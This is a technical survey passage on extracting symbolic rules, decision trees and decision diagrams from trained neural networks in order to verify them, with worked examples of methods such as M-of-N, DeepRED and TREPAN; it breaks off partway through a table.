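# Extracting rules and programs from trained neural networks in order to verify them

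## Neural networks, symbolic models and what verification asks for

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Extraction means deriving from a trained network (the original network) a second model that gives the same answers, or nearly the same, in a form that people can read and logic tools can analyze. This extracted model may be a set of rules, a decision tree, an automaton or a program. The first method dates from 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. After a long decline, the subject has revived in recent years. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) selected 89 papers on feedforward networks alone.

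Much of that literature was written to explain networks to their users. Verification needs something stronger, a proof that a system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Testing cannot provide this proof, because a network can pass every test its developers run and still fail on an untested input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, cites experiments in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make an autonomous vehicle miss it.

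When tests of ordinary software miss a case, an engineer can read the code that handles it, but a neural network's weights contain no such statement to read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributed this partly to the number of weights (hundreds or thousands in a typical network then, billions in the largest now) and partly to how they interact. The effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. A concept that matters to the task may also correspond to a pattern across many internal units, each of which takes part in other patterns.

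### Three kinds of network

A feedforward network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, the last layer usually has one unit per class, and the network's answer is the class with the largest output. Networks of this type are also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

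A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, called the hidden state, which is a list of numbers. At each symbol, it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the symbol. Albarghouthi points out that this loop runs once per input symbol, so for any given input length one can unroll the network into an ordinary network without loops.

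The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes all positions in parallel. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens at other positions (only earlier ones, in the usual language model) and adds a weighted mix of information from them. MLP layers are small feedforward networks that act on each position separately. After several rounds of attention and MLP layers, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

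### Four kinds of extracted model

Craven worked through a network small enough to check by hand. It has five true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The single output unit answers "yes" when the weighted sum plus the bias exceeds zero, so the network computes

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9.

Three **if-then rules** describe it completely:

```
IF x1 AND x2 AND x3     THEN yes
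IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN yes
IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN yes
```

The second rule applies when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. The sum is then at least 10, because x₃ can only raise it and x₄ has no effect, so the answer is "yes" whatever those two are. Without the condition on x₅, the sum could drop to 6 and the rule would be wrong for some inputs. Five true-or-false inputs allow only 32 combinations, and any network with finitely many possible inputs and answers has an exact set of rules, though it may be enormous. For continuous inputs, the conditions become ranges, such as "temperature between 20 and 25".

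A **decision tree** is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the final result. This one gives the same 32 answers as the rules:

```
x1 false: no
x1 true:  are at least two of (x2, x3, NOT x5) true?  if so yes, if not no
```

A **finite automaton** suits sequences. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. The two states below are enough to recognise strings of 0s and 1s, of any length, that contain an even number of 1s:

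```
EVEN (start, accept): on 0 stay, on 1 go to ODD
ODD  (reject):        on 0 stay, on 1 go to EVEN
```

A recurrent network closely resembles an automaton, but its hidden state is a list of real numbers, which can take far more values than any readable automaton has states.

A **program** can also count and calculate. The following two lines check whether a string holds as many a's as b's, which no finite automaton can do for strings of every length, since the difference can outgrow any fixed number of states:

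```
d = (number of a's) - (number of b's)
return d == 0
```

A symbolic model can still be hard to read. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. A rule set with thousands of conditions may be no easier for a person to follow than the network's weights, though it may still be easier for a proof tool to handle.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

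A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A counterexample is an input on which the system violates the specification (or, when comparing two models, an input on which they disagree). A program that computes factorials can have a complete specification, because mathematics defines the right answer for every input. Alan Turing proved such a program correct in 1949, instruction by instruction. Nobody can similarly specify which images show a cat, and Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic aim for deep learning. People can usually specify partial properties instead. For example, a small change to an image should leave its label unchanged. A collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when another approaches from the left. A network that describes scenes should never place A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A.

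One exception is *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which reports a proof that a network for estimating a camera's offset and viewing angle stays within a stated error on every input of interest. This task has a measurable right answer, unlike recognising cats.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how far testing and proof can come apart. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two ReLU networks of the same shape, each of which takes in two numbers and returns one. The first computes

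ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs, and that one remark is a proof for all real numbers. The second network has less obliging weights:

```
h1 = ReLU( 0.33*x1 + 0.20*x2)
h2 = ReLU(-0.10*x1 + 1.13*x2)
h3 = ReLU( 1.03*x1 - 1.03*x2)
output = 0.24*h1 + 0.84*h2 + 0.97*h3 + 0.07
```

Bollig lists three of its outputs: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). This network, too, appears to return the larger input, with a small error. Suppose the specification requires the output to be within 1 of the larger input for all inputs between 0 and 100. All three tests pass, but the inputs (100, 0) produce 107.9, a counterexample. By the same arithmetic, the failures fill about 3 per cent of the allowed square, in a thin wedge where the second input is small compared with the first.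 Twenty tests at random points would miss the wedge about half the time.

The specification does hold on part of the square, and the proof is short. When x₁ is no larger than x₂, h3 is zero, the totals at h1 and h2 are not negative, so neither is cut off, and the whole network reduces to 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂. This differs from x₂ by at most 0.69 anywhere in the range. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

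Verification tools can apply this kind of reasoning directly to a network, without extraction, but this becomes difficult as networks grow. Three ReLU units allow at most eight patterns of "on" and "off", and each additional unit can double that number. Bollig notes that real networks can have millions of parameters. A compact extracted model can avoid this problem, provided that it is related to the network in the right way.

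### Accuracy and fidelity

Two different scores describe how good an extracted model is. Accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer for the task. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original network, right or wrong. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes them as

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

where f_R is the extracted rule set, f_N the network, h the correct answer and x an input from the test set. Both scores therefore belong to a particular set of inputs, and a high fidelity on one set is only statistical evidence about the rest.

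The two can move apart. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, on which the network and the extracted model do as follows:

| | Extracted model right | Extracted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Network wrong** | 30 | 0 |

The network's accuracy is 70 per cent and the extracted model's is 90 per cent, but they agree on 60 of the 100 questions, so the fidelity is 60 per cent. For 100 per cent fidelity, the extracted model would have to copy all 30 of the network's mistakes, and its accuracy would fall to 70 per cent. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and reports that many researchers had found rules that generalised better than the network they came from.

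His answer was to separate two goals. Fidelity doesn't matter to someone who uses the network only as a step towards an accurate, readable model. Someone who wants to understand the network needs fidelity and can ignore accuracy; rules more accurate than the network are unwelcome because they misdescribe it. The same division applies to proofs. If an engineer discards the network and uses the extracted model instead, a proof about that model is a proof about the system in use, however low the fidelity. If the network stays in service, the extracted model has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

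Extracted models with higher fidelity are often harder to read. *ERIC* (2020), a paper on extraction from convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition), attributes this trade-off to the information lost when a method turns continuous quantities into discrete ones. A model with perfect fidelity to a network can still work differently inside. The decision tree above matches Craven's network on all 32 inputs, but the tree tests inputs in sequence, while the network adds up weights.

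### Reading the weights or querying the network

Researchers still use the classification that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It compares methods by the form of their rules, how much of the network's internal structure they use, whether they work across different architectures and training regimes, the quality of the extracted rules and the computation required. The second criterion divides methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic, and later surveys repeat these three names.

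Decompositional methods use a network's weights to derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then substitute these rules into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) present a method of this kind and claim that its rules give the same prediction as the network on any input.

Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs and fit a symbolic model to the pairs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree in this way. Because pedagogical methods need only a model's outputs, they work on almost any model.

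Eclectic methods mix the two, using knowledge of the network's structure or weights to help a learning algorithm. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) describes an algorithm that learns a small decision tree for every unit from the values that pass through it, then joins the trees along the network's connections. Al Iqbal concedes that the joined rules would be as incomprehensible as the network, and adds a final step to simplify them logically.

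The classes are less distinct than their names suggest. Zhou classifies validity interval analysis, a 1995 method by Sebastian Thrun, as pedagogical, presumably because its rules go straight from inputs to outputs. But according to Craven, the method tests a rule by propagating ranges of values through the network's units, which requires knowing the weights. A 1998 revision of the classification added a fourth class, compositional, mainly for methods that extract automata from recurrent networks.

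Verifying a network by querying it requires either trying every input, which is possible only when there are few enough to list, or making some further assumption about the untried ones. An argument from the weights can cover all inputs at once, but many methods that read the weights use approximations that lose this advantage.

A proof about an extracted model applies to the original network only if there is also a proof of how closely the two agree. Suppose an analyst looks at Bollig's three outputs and extracts the program "return the larger input". The analyst can easily prove that this program never returns more than 100 when both inputs lie between 0 and 100. The proof is correct, but the network returns 107.9 for a pair of inputs in that range. If the analyst had also proved that the program and the network agree on every input in the range, the limit of 100 would have applied to the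 network too. A proof that they never differ by more than 8 would have given a weaker but true bound of 108. Agreement on three test inputs doesn't bound the network's output on other inputs.

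## Reading rules out of the weights

### From one unit to a rule

The smallest thing to translate is a single threshold unit, which answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Take four inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1 and a threshold of 3.5. Any two of the first three inputs add up to at least 3.9, which is enough. One of them alone contributes at most 2.1, and the fourth input can raise that only to 2.2. On all 16 combinations, then, the unit computes

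```
IF at least 2 of (x1, x2, x3) THEN yes
```

and x₄ makes no difference.

The early decompositional methods found such rules by search, an approach Towell and Shavlik (1993) call SUBSET in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. A simple version tests whether any single input can push the sum over the threshold, then tries every pair, every triple and so on. It writes each sufficient combination as a rule and deletes any rule that a shorter one makes redundant. For the unit above, it returns three rules, one for each pair among x₁, x₂ and x₃.

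SUBSET runs a second search to account for negative weights. For every sufficient set of positive inputs, it finds the smallest sets of negative inputs that would bring the sum back below the threshold, and adds conditions to the rule that exclude them. In Craven's five-input network, this search adds "NOT x₅" to the rule for x₁ and x₂. When x₃ is also on, x₅ cannot bring the sum below the threshold, so the rule for x₁, x₂ and x₃ needs no extra condition.

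A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets to search, and the resulting rule set can also be very large. Suppose a unit has 20 equal weights and fires when at least 10 inputs are on. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 inputs out of 20. A rule set that only joins conditions with AND needs a separate rule for each choice, because an input with exactly those 10 on matches none of the other rules. A faster search would not reduce the number of rules, but the M-of-N form, "at least 10 of these 20", expresses them all in one line.

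Researchers therefore cut the search short or avoided it. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano's 1988 method allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of rules per unit, which left about 300 rules for each of their two main tasks. Alexander and Mozer compared a unit's weights with templates for particular logical expressions, and could match ANDs and ORs in linear time. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) also lists a method by Tsukimoto that runs in polynomial time, whereas the search method KT takes exponential time.

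### The M-of-N algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often spelled out M-of-N conditions, and wrote an algorithm that looks for those directly. It works on knowledge-based networks, which start life as rules. A program called KBANN takes rough expert rules for a task and turns them into units, with heavy weights on the conditions each rule mentions. It adds light links to other inputs so that training can amend the rules. After training, the M-of-N algorithm converts the network back in six steps:

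1. For each unit, group incoming links with similar weights, merging the two closest groups until no two lie within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a group by the group's average.
3. Drop the groups that cannot change whether the unit fires. Then run the training examples with one group at a time set to zero, and drop any group that no example needs.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, using a steeper activation function that is closer to a yes-or-no step.
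5. Write each unit as a weighted count of true conditions that has to exceed a threshold.
6. Rewrite that as plain M-of-N rules, unless this would take more than five of them.

On the four-input unit, the first two steps give x₁, x₂ and x₃ a common weight of 2.0 and leave x₄ in a group of its own. The possible totals without x₄ are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and adding 0.1 never carries one of them across 3.5, so the third step drops x₄. The result is "2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃)". Towell and Shavlik's own illustration of the last step is less tidy:

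```
A if 10.0 < 5.1 * (number true of B, C, D, E)
          + 3.5 * (number true of X, Y, Z)
```

This becomes three rules for A, which holds if two of the first group hold, if one of the first group and two of the second hold, or if all three of the second hold.

Averaging weights can change what a unit computes. If the four-input unit had a threshold of 2.0, x₁ alone (weight 2.1) would activate it, but x₂ alone (weight 1.9) would not. Once both weights are averaged to 2.0, the two inputs have the same effect, and adjusting the bias cannot restore the difference.

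The main tests came from molecular biology. One task was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell removes when it makes proteins, in 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides. The experts' starting rules were right on 50 and 61 per cent of the examples. On new examples the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the trained networks, with no statistically significant difference on either task. Fidelity, which Towell and Shavlik measured on the training examples, looks like this:

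| Agreement with the network | Splice junctions | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSET, all examples | 86% | 87% |
| M-of-N, all examples | 93% | 99% |
| SUBSET, where the network was wrong | 38% | 24% |
| M-of-N, where the network was wrong | 31% | 10% |

The bottom row matters most for verification. The M-of-N rules seldom repeat the network's mistakes. Towell and Shavlik plausibly suggest that this is because extraction removes many weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This helps if the rules are to replace the network, but a proof about the rules would miss many of the cases in which the network fails.

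The M-of-N rules were much easier to read than SUBSET's. SUBSET needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoters. Nine M-of-N rules, extracted from a network trained on all the promoter examples, replaced about 3,000 links, though several of the nine kept their weighted sums and Towell and Shavlik themselves call them "somewhat murky". The rules also showed that the network had learned to disregard the conditions experts had supplied about the twist of the DNA helix.

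Those tasks have no known correct rule set, so Towell and Shavlik added two artificial ones that do. In the harder of the two, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary AND rules of six conditions each, but only one M-of-N rule with two clauses, "at least two" and "not at least three". They started from deliberately damaged rules, trained the network and then extracted rules from it. Whenever M-of-N extraction learned this task, it recovered the correct rule. But under seven of the 15 kinds of damage, the network could not learn its training examples.

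### Units that are neither on nor off

Everything so far treats a hidden unit as a yes-or-no condition. But the units in Towell and Shavlik's networks use the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and their method assumes that training leaves each unit's output close to 0 or 1. El Mekkaoui and colleagues say that decompositional methods generally make this assumption.

As an example of what goes wrong without it, suppose three hidden units each feed an output unit with weight 2, and the output unit's threshold is 3.5. The extracted rule is "at least two hidden units are on", where "on" means an activation above 0.5.

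| Hidden values | Weighted sum | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 2.8 | no | yes |
| 1, 0.45, 0.45 | 3.8 | yes | no |

The rule errs in both directions, and in a network with several layers each such error becomes a wrong input to the next rule.

Al Iqbal deals with this by multiplying each unit's total by a constant greater than 100 during training, which makes the logistic curve almost a step. The rules then fit better, but only for networks trained this way, and retraining an existing network produces a different one. ReLU units fit the on-or-off assumption even less well, because their output has no upper limit and "on" covers every positive number.

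Thrun's validity interval analysis works with ranges of values, so it doesn't need rounding. Suppose that, for every input a proposed rule covers, the first two hidden units in the example are at least 0.9. The third can't be negative, so the weighted sum is at least 3.6 and the answer must be "yes". This proves the rule for the network with its actual values. The method can fail to confirm a true rule, because separate ranges ignore how units rise and fall together.

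### Joining rules across layers

Substituting the rules for separate units into one another can multiply their number. Suppose extraction has produced these three rules for an output and two hidden units, H₁ and H₂:

```
yes  if  H1 AND NOT H2
H1   if  at least 2 of (x1, x2, x3)
H2   if  x3 AND x4
```

H₁ can be true in three ways (one per pair) and H₂ can be false in two (x₃ off or x₄ off). Combining them gives six candidate rules. Two of these demand that x₃ be both on and off, so four remain:

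```
yes  if  x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3
yes  if  x1 AND x2 AND NOT x4
yes  if  x1 AND x3 AND NOT x4
yes  if  x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4
```

The number of alternatives multiplies at each AND, and again at every further layer. Towell and Shavlik avoid this by keeping hidden units such as H₁ and H₂ as intermediate concepts. In their networks each hidden unit begins with a name from the expert's rules, and they assume that training does not change its meaning much. Hidden units in ordinary deep networks have no such names and, as *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out, need not correspond to features a person would recognise.

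*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended extraction by substitution to networks with several hidden layers, building on CRED, a 2001 method for a single hidden layer. DeepRED first runs the training examples through the network and records the value of every unit. For one output class, it then fits a decision tree that predicts the class from the values in the last hidden layer. The tree contains tests such as "h₂ > 0.5". For each distinct test, DeepRED fits another tree that predicts the result of the test from the values in the layer below, and it repeats this step down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules from these trees into one another layer by layer, deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions along the way.

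This removes the need for units that are nearly on or off, because the tree-learning algorithm picks its own cut points and can use several for the same unit. The trees are still fitted to recorded examples, so nothing guarantees that they match the network on other inputs.

Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks with various settings. About 46 per cent of the runs failed, 54 because they exceeded 10,000 megabytes of memory and 11 because they took more than 24 hours. The hardest case was a network that tells handwritten 1s from other digits. It is tiny by current standards, with 784 pixel inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, but only 4 of its 21 runs finished, all of them after a separate procedure had pruned unimportant inputs.

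The best result came from a network built by hand to compute the parity of eight bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that agreed with the network on every input. They contained 1,024 conditions, the minimum for rules of this form (128 rules of eight conditions each). A decision tree fitted directly to the network's answers on the same examples did no better than guessing on new ones. DeepRED did better because the network combines bits in pairs. For four bits, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of the first pair, of the second pair, and of the two pairs' results, so four of the 16 possible inputs are enough to learn all the intermediate rules.

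That advantage did not hold on every task. On one artificial task, whose classes depend on comparisons between inputs, DeepRED's best rules beat the directly fitted tree. On another, which suits decision trees, the fitted tree was both smaller and more faithful. Zilke and colleagues report most fidelities only as points on plots. For these two tasks, the plots cover fidelities from 85 to 100 per cent and rule sets of up to about 300 conditions. More training data sometimes lowered DeepRED's fidelity, and they leave the reason open.

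Of the 14 methods in Hailesilassie's review, DeepRED was the only one designed for deep networks. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, one of whom also helped develop DeepRED, first retrain the deep network so that rules are easier to extract. The rules then describe the retrained network rather than the original, as with Al Iqbal's steep units.

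### ReLU networks as decision trees

A ReLU network can be translated into a decision tree without fitting or rounding. For any fixed pattern of "on" and "off" units, the network only multiplies by its weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of its inputs. The tree checks whether each unit is on, one at a time, and each leaf holds the linear function for the resulting pattern.

Here is a network with one input and two hidden units:

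output = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 3)

The first unit is on when x > 1 and the second when x > 3, which gives this tree:

```
x > 1?
  no:   x > 3?   no: output = 0        yes: impossible
  yes:  x > 3?   no: output = x - 1    yes: output = 5 - x
```

No number is both at most 1 and greater than 3, so we can remove one of the four leaves. With the other three, we can prove that the output is at most 2 for every real x. The first leaf always gives 0, the second gives at most 2 because x is at most 3 there, and the third gives less than 2 because x is greater than 3. The tree computes the same function as the network, so this bound also holds for the network.

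In a deeper network, the questions change from branch to branch. Once we know which first-layer units are on, the total at a second-layer unit is again a linear function of the original inputs, so checking whether that unit is on means testing another linear inequality. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives this construction for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, including those with skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the next layer. Aytekin claims that it works for any activation function, but with a smooth function such as the logistic, each question has infinitely many possible answers. Aytekin concedes that an infinitely wide tree may not be useful.

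Even the finite trees are usually hopeless to write down. A network with n ReLU units gives a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ leaves, and 64 units in the first layer are enough for 2⁶⁴ branches. How many of those patterns can really occur depends on the number of inputs. With one input, n first-layer units cut a line at n points. With two inputs they cut a plane along n straight lines. With at least as many inputs as units, every pattern may be possible:

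| Units in the first layer | Patterns, 1 input | Patterns, 2 inputs | Patterns, n or more inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |
| 64 | 65 | 2,081 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

These are maximums, and they suggest that exact trees are realistic for small networks with very few inputs, such as simple controllers, but not for networks that take images as input.

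Aytekin's experiments belong to the first group. A network with four hidden units learned to approximate y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, of which five remained after Aytekin removed impossible branches and redundant tests. These five straight-line pieces show two problems that a low test error would hide. They are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. And for every x above 1 the output is 3.47x − 2.83, which at x = 10 is about 32 instead of 100. In a second network, which separates two crescent-shaped clouds of points, some of the tree's regions contained no training data.

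To shrink the tree further, Aytekin suggests pruning every leaf that no training example reaches and treating inputs that land there as invalid, if the application permits. Unlike removing leaves that no input can reach, this breaks the tree's equivalence with the network. A specification that covers all inputs also covers the pruned regions, where testing provides the least evidence.

The tree is also hard to read, even though it is exact, because each question compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a constant. For a 784-pixel image, that can involve 784 coefficients per question.

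Later work keeps the exactness and looks for more convenient forms. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, execute a ReLU network symbolically, with variables in place of numbers, to produce a "typed affine decision structure" that computes the same function. These structures form a linear algebra, so one can add and subtract them like vectors. In principle, subtracting the structures of two networks gives the exact difference between the networks on every input, though the number of patterns still limits the size of the networks. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) instead treats each run of the network as one path through a decision tree and works out the path from the internal structure involved in that run. It aims for a tree that is equivalent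 to the network for a given set of decisions, which is a weaker requirement than equivalence on every possible input.

### Binarised networks as decision diagrams

A decision tree repeats itself whenever two branches lead to the same remaining question. A binary decision diagram stores the shared part once. It is a graph of yes-or-no questions about single inputs, with one starting point and two end points, "yes" and "no". In an ordered diagram (OBDD) every path asks about the inputs in the same order. For the unit at the start of this section, four questions are enough:

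```
A: x1?   0 -> B     1 -> C
B: x2?   0 -> no    1 -> D
C: x2?   0 -> D     1 -> yes
D: x3?   0 -> no    1 -> yes
```

Both B and C lead to D, because in either case exactly one input so far has been on and the answer depends on x₃. The same sharing gives a much smaller representation of the unit that fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on. The diagram only has to keep count of the 1s and 0s seen so far, so it needs 110 questions, while the rule set needed 184,756 conjunctions.

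The method requires each input and unit to take one of two values, as they do by design in binarised networks. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) uses a version in which each unit outputs 1 when its weighted sum plus bias is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The weights may be any real numbers.

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compile binary neural networks into OBDDs and into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a more general form whose branches can depend on whole formulas. They start from an algorithm that compiles a single unit in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that the time depends on the numerical size of the weights as well as how many there are. With whole-number weights, the diagram only has to track the running total of the weighted inputs, and small weights allow few different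 totals. The diagrams for single units then have to be combined into one for the network. This step can take the most computation, since the combined diagram may be far larger than its components. They report that compact SDDs were feasible in their experiments.

Once the diagram exists, several questions that are hard for a network become quick, in the sense that the time grows in step with the size of the diagram:

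- Does the network ever answer "yes"? Look for a path to the "yes" end point.
- For how many inputs does it answer "yes"? Work upwards from the end points and add up. For "at least 10 of 20" the count is 616,666, and a single pass through 110 questions finds it without trying a million inputs.
- What is the smallest number of input bits one must flip to change the answer for a given input? Look for the cheapest path to the other end point.
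- Do two networks compute the same function? As *BDD4BNN* (2021) recalls from earlier work by Bryant, OBDDs can serve as a canonical form. With the same order of inputs and all repetition removed, equal functions have identical diagrams.

Shi and colleagues use a diagram to compute a network's expected robustness, an average over its inputs. In a case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data both had very high accuracy but differed greatly in robustness, which test accuracy alone would not have shown. *BDD4BNN* also answers quantitative questions about binarised networks, in addition to yes-or-no verification. All these answers are exact for the binarised network, but not for a network with real-valued activations that was rounded to produce it.

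### Which tasks are hard

Standard arguments from complexity theory show that compiling one unit into rules can take little computation even though compiling a whole network takes much more. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, a technical report by Golea (1996), addresses this subject.

Checking a proposed rule against one threshold unit is easy. The rule "IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN yes" holds if the sum exceeds the threshold when x₁ and x₂ are true and the other inputs take their least favourable values. This shortcut fails for networks with a hidden layer. Any logical formula of the form "(a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR c OR NOT d) AND …", with three terms in each bracket, can be turned into such a network. Each bracket gets one hidden unit, which fires when the bracket is true, and the output unit fires when all the hidden units do. The network answers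 "yes" for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether such formulas have a solution is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most researchers think none exists. Deciding whether a threshold network ever answers "yes" is just as hard.

Two hidden units are enough to make the problem hard if the weights can be very large. In one such network, the first unit fires when the weighted sum is at least T, the second fires when it is greater than T, and the output fires when the first is on and the second is off. The network can output "yes" only if some of the weights add up to exactly T, and deciding whether any do is another NP-complete problem (subset sum). With small whole-number weights this network is easy, since a diagram can track the running total. The network built from brackets stays hard even though its weights are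 small, because it has many units. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for one unit therefore doesn't yield a fast algorithm for a whole network.

Extracting an exact set of satisfiable AND rules for "yes" is at least as hard as deciding whether the network ever answers "yes", because the set is empty exactly when the network never does. Finding the shortest exact set is at least as hard as finding any exact set. If the shortest set has 184,756 rules, writing it down takes at least that many steps, however easy each rule is to find.

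Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* studies the complexity of checking three properties of a rule set: whether the rules apply to the network, whether they are free of contradictions, and whether they determine an output for every input. For simple AND rules over yes-or-no inputs, only the second check is easy. The first is hard because checking the rule "for any input, answer no" means determining whether the network ever answers "yes". The second only requires comparing the rules in pairs, since two rules with different conclusions contradict each other unless one requires a condition that the other forbids. The third is hard even without a network, because a gap in the rules can be as difficult to find as a solution to a logical formula. A complete decision tree or diagram has no such gaps, because every input follows exactly one path to an answer.

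## Learning a decision tree from the network's answers

An exact tree grows so large because it has to account for every pattern of active units. Pedagogical methods instead fit an approximate tree to the network's answers, so the user can limit the tree's size.

The network can also label invented inputs, which helps most deep in the tree. Ordinary tree-learning programs divide their data at every question, so the last questions rest on very few examples. For instance, one data set discussed below covers 303 heart patients, and a tree with five levels of questions can divide them among 32 leaves, which leaves fewer than ten patients per leaf on average. Extraction can add made-up patients because the right label is whatever the network answers, so nobody needs to know whether such a patient would really have heart disease.

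### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN, the algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, works as follows:

1. Run the network on its own training examples and replace their labels with its answers.
2. Model the inputs. For a feature with a few possible values, count how often each occurs in the training data. For a continuous feature, put a small bell curve on every observed value and add up the curves.
3. At each node, collect the conditions on the path from the root and draw random inputs that satisfy them, until there are at least 1,000 examples, real and invented.
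4. Run the network on the invented inputs.
5. Find the single-feature test that best separates the answers. Then add conditions one at a time to turn it into an M-of-N test, each time either keeping M or raising it by one.
6. Create a child node for each result of the test. If nearly all inputs at a child get the same answer, make it a leaf.
7. Expand the most promising remaining node next, and stop when none is left or the tree reaches its size limit.

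Step 7 ranks the waiting nodes by this score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated fraction of those inputs on which the tree built so far agrees with the network. Suppose 40 per cent of inputs reach one node, with 90 per cent agreement, and 10 per cent reach another, with 50 per cent agreement. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first. A node that one input in 1,000 reaches cannot score above 0.001, even if the tree disagrees with the network on all of those inputs. This ordering makes sense for describing a network's typical behaviour, but a specification may well concern rare inputs.

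The rule for leaves also tolerates errors. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when it can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 5 per cent of the inputs there get an answer other than the most common one. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 identical answers in a row are enough.

Step 3 is more complicated when the path contains an M-of-N test. In Craven's example, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is true half the time, and the node requires x₁ > 0.4 and at least one of "x₁ < 0.6" and "x₂ is true". Once x₁ is above 0.4, those two conditions have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and draws the remaining values freely. This makes x₂ true in 80 per cent of the drawn inputs, whereas the exact figure under the model is 75 per cent. TREPAN never uses a feature in two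 M-of-N tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies them all could be as hard as solving the logical formulas in the previous section.

### A split chosen from queried labels

Take the four-input unit from the previous section, which answers "yes" when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on and for which x₄ makes no difference. Suppose only four training examples reach the node:

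```
x1 x2 x3 x4   network's answer
1  1  0  1    yes
1  0  1  1    yes
0  1  0  0    no
1  0  0  0    no
```

By coincidence, x₄ separates these examples perfectly, so a program limited to single-feature tests would choose the one input that has no effect. Running the network on all 16 input combinations corrects this. The table shows each test's information gain, the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the answer. Half the answers are "yes", so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit.

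| Test | Gain on the 4 examples | Gain on all 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
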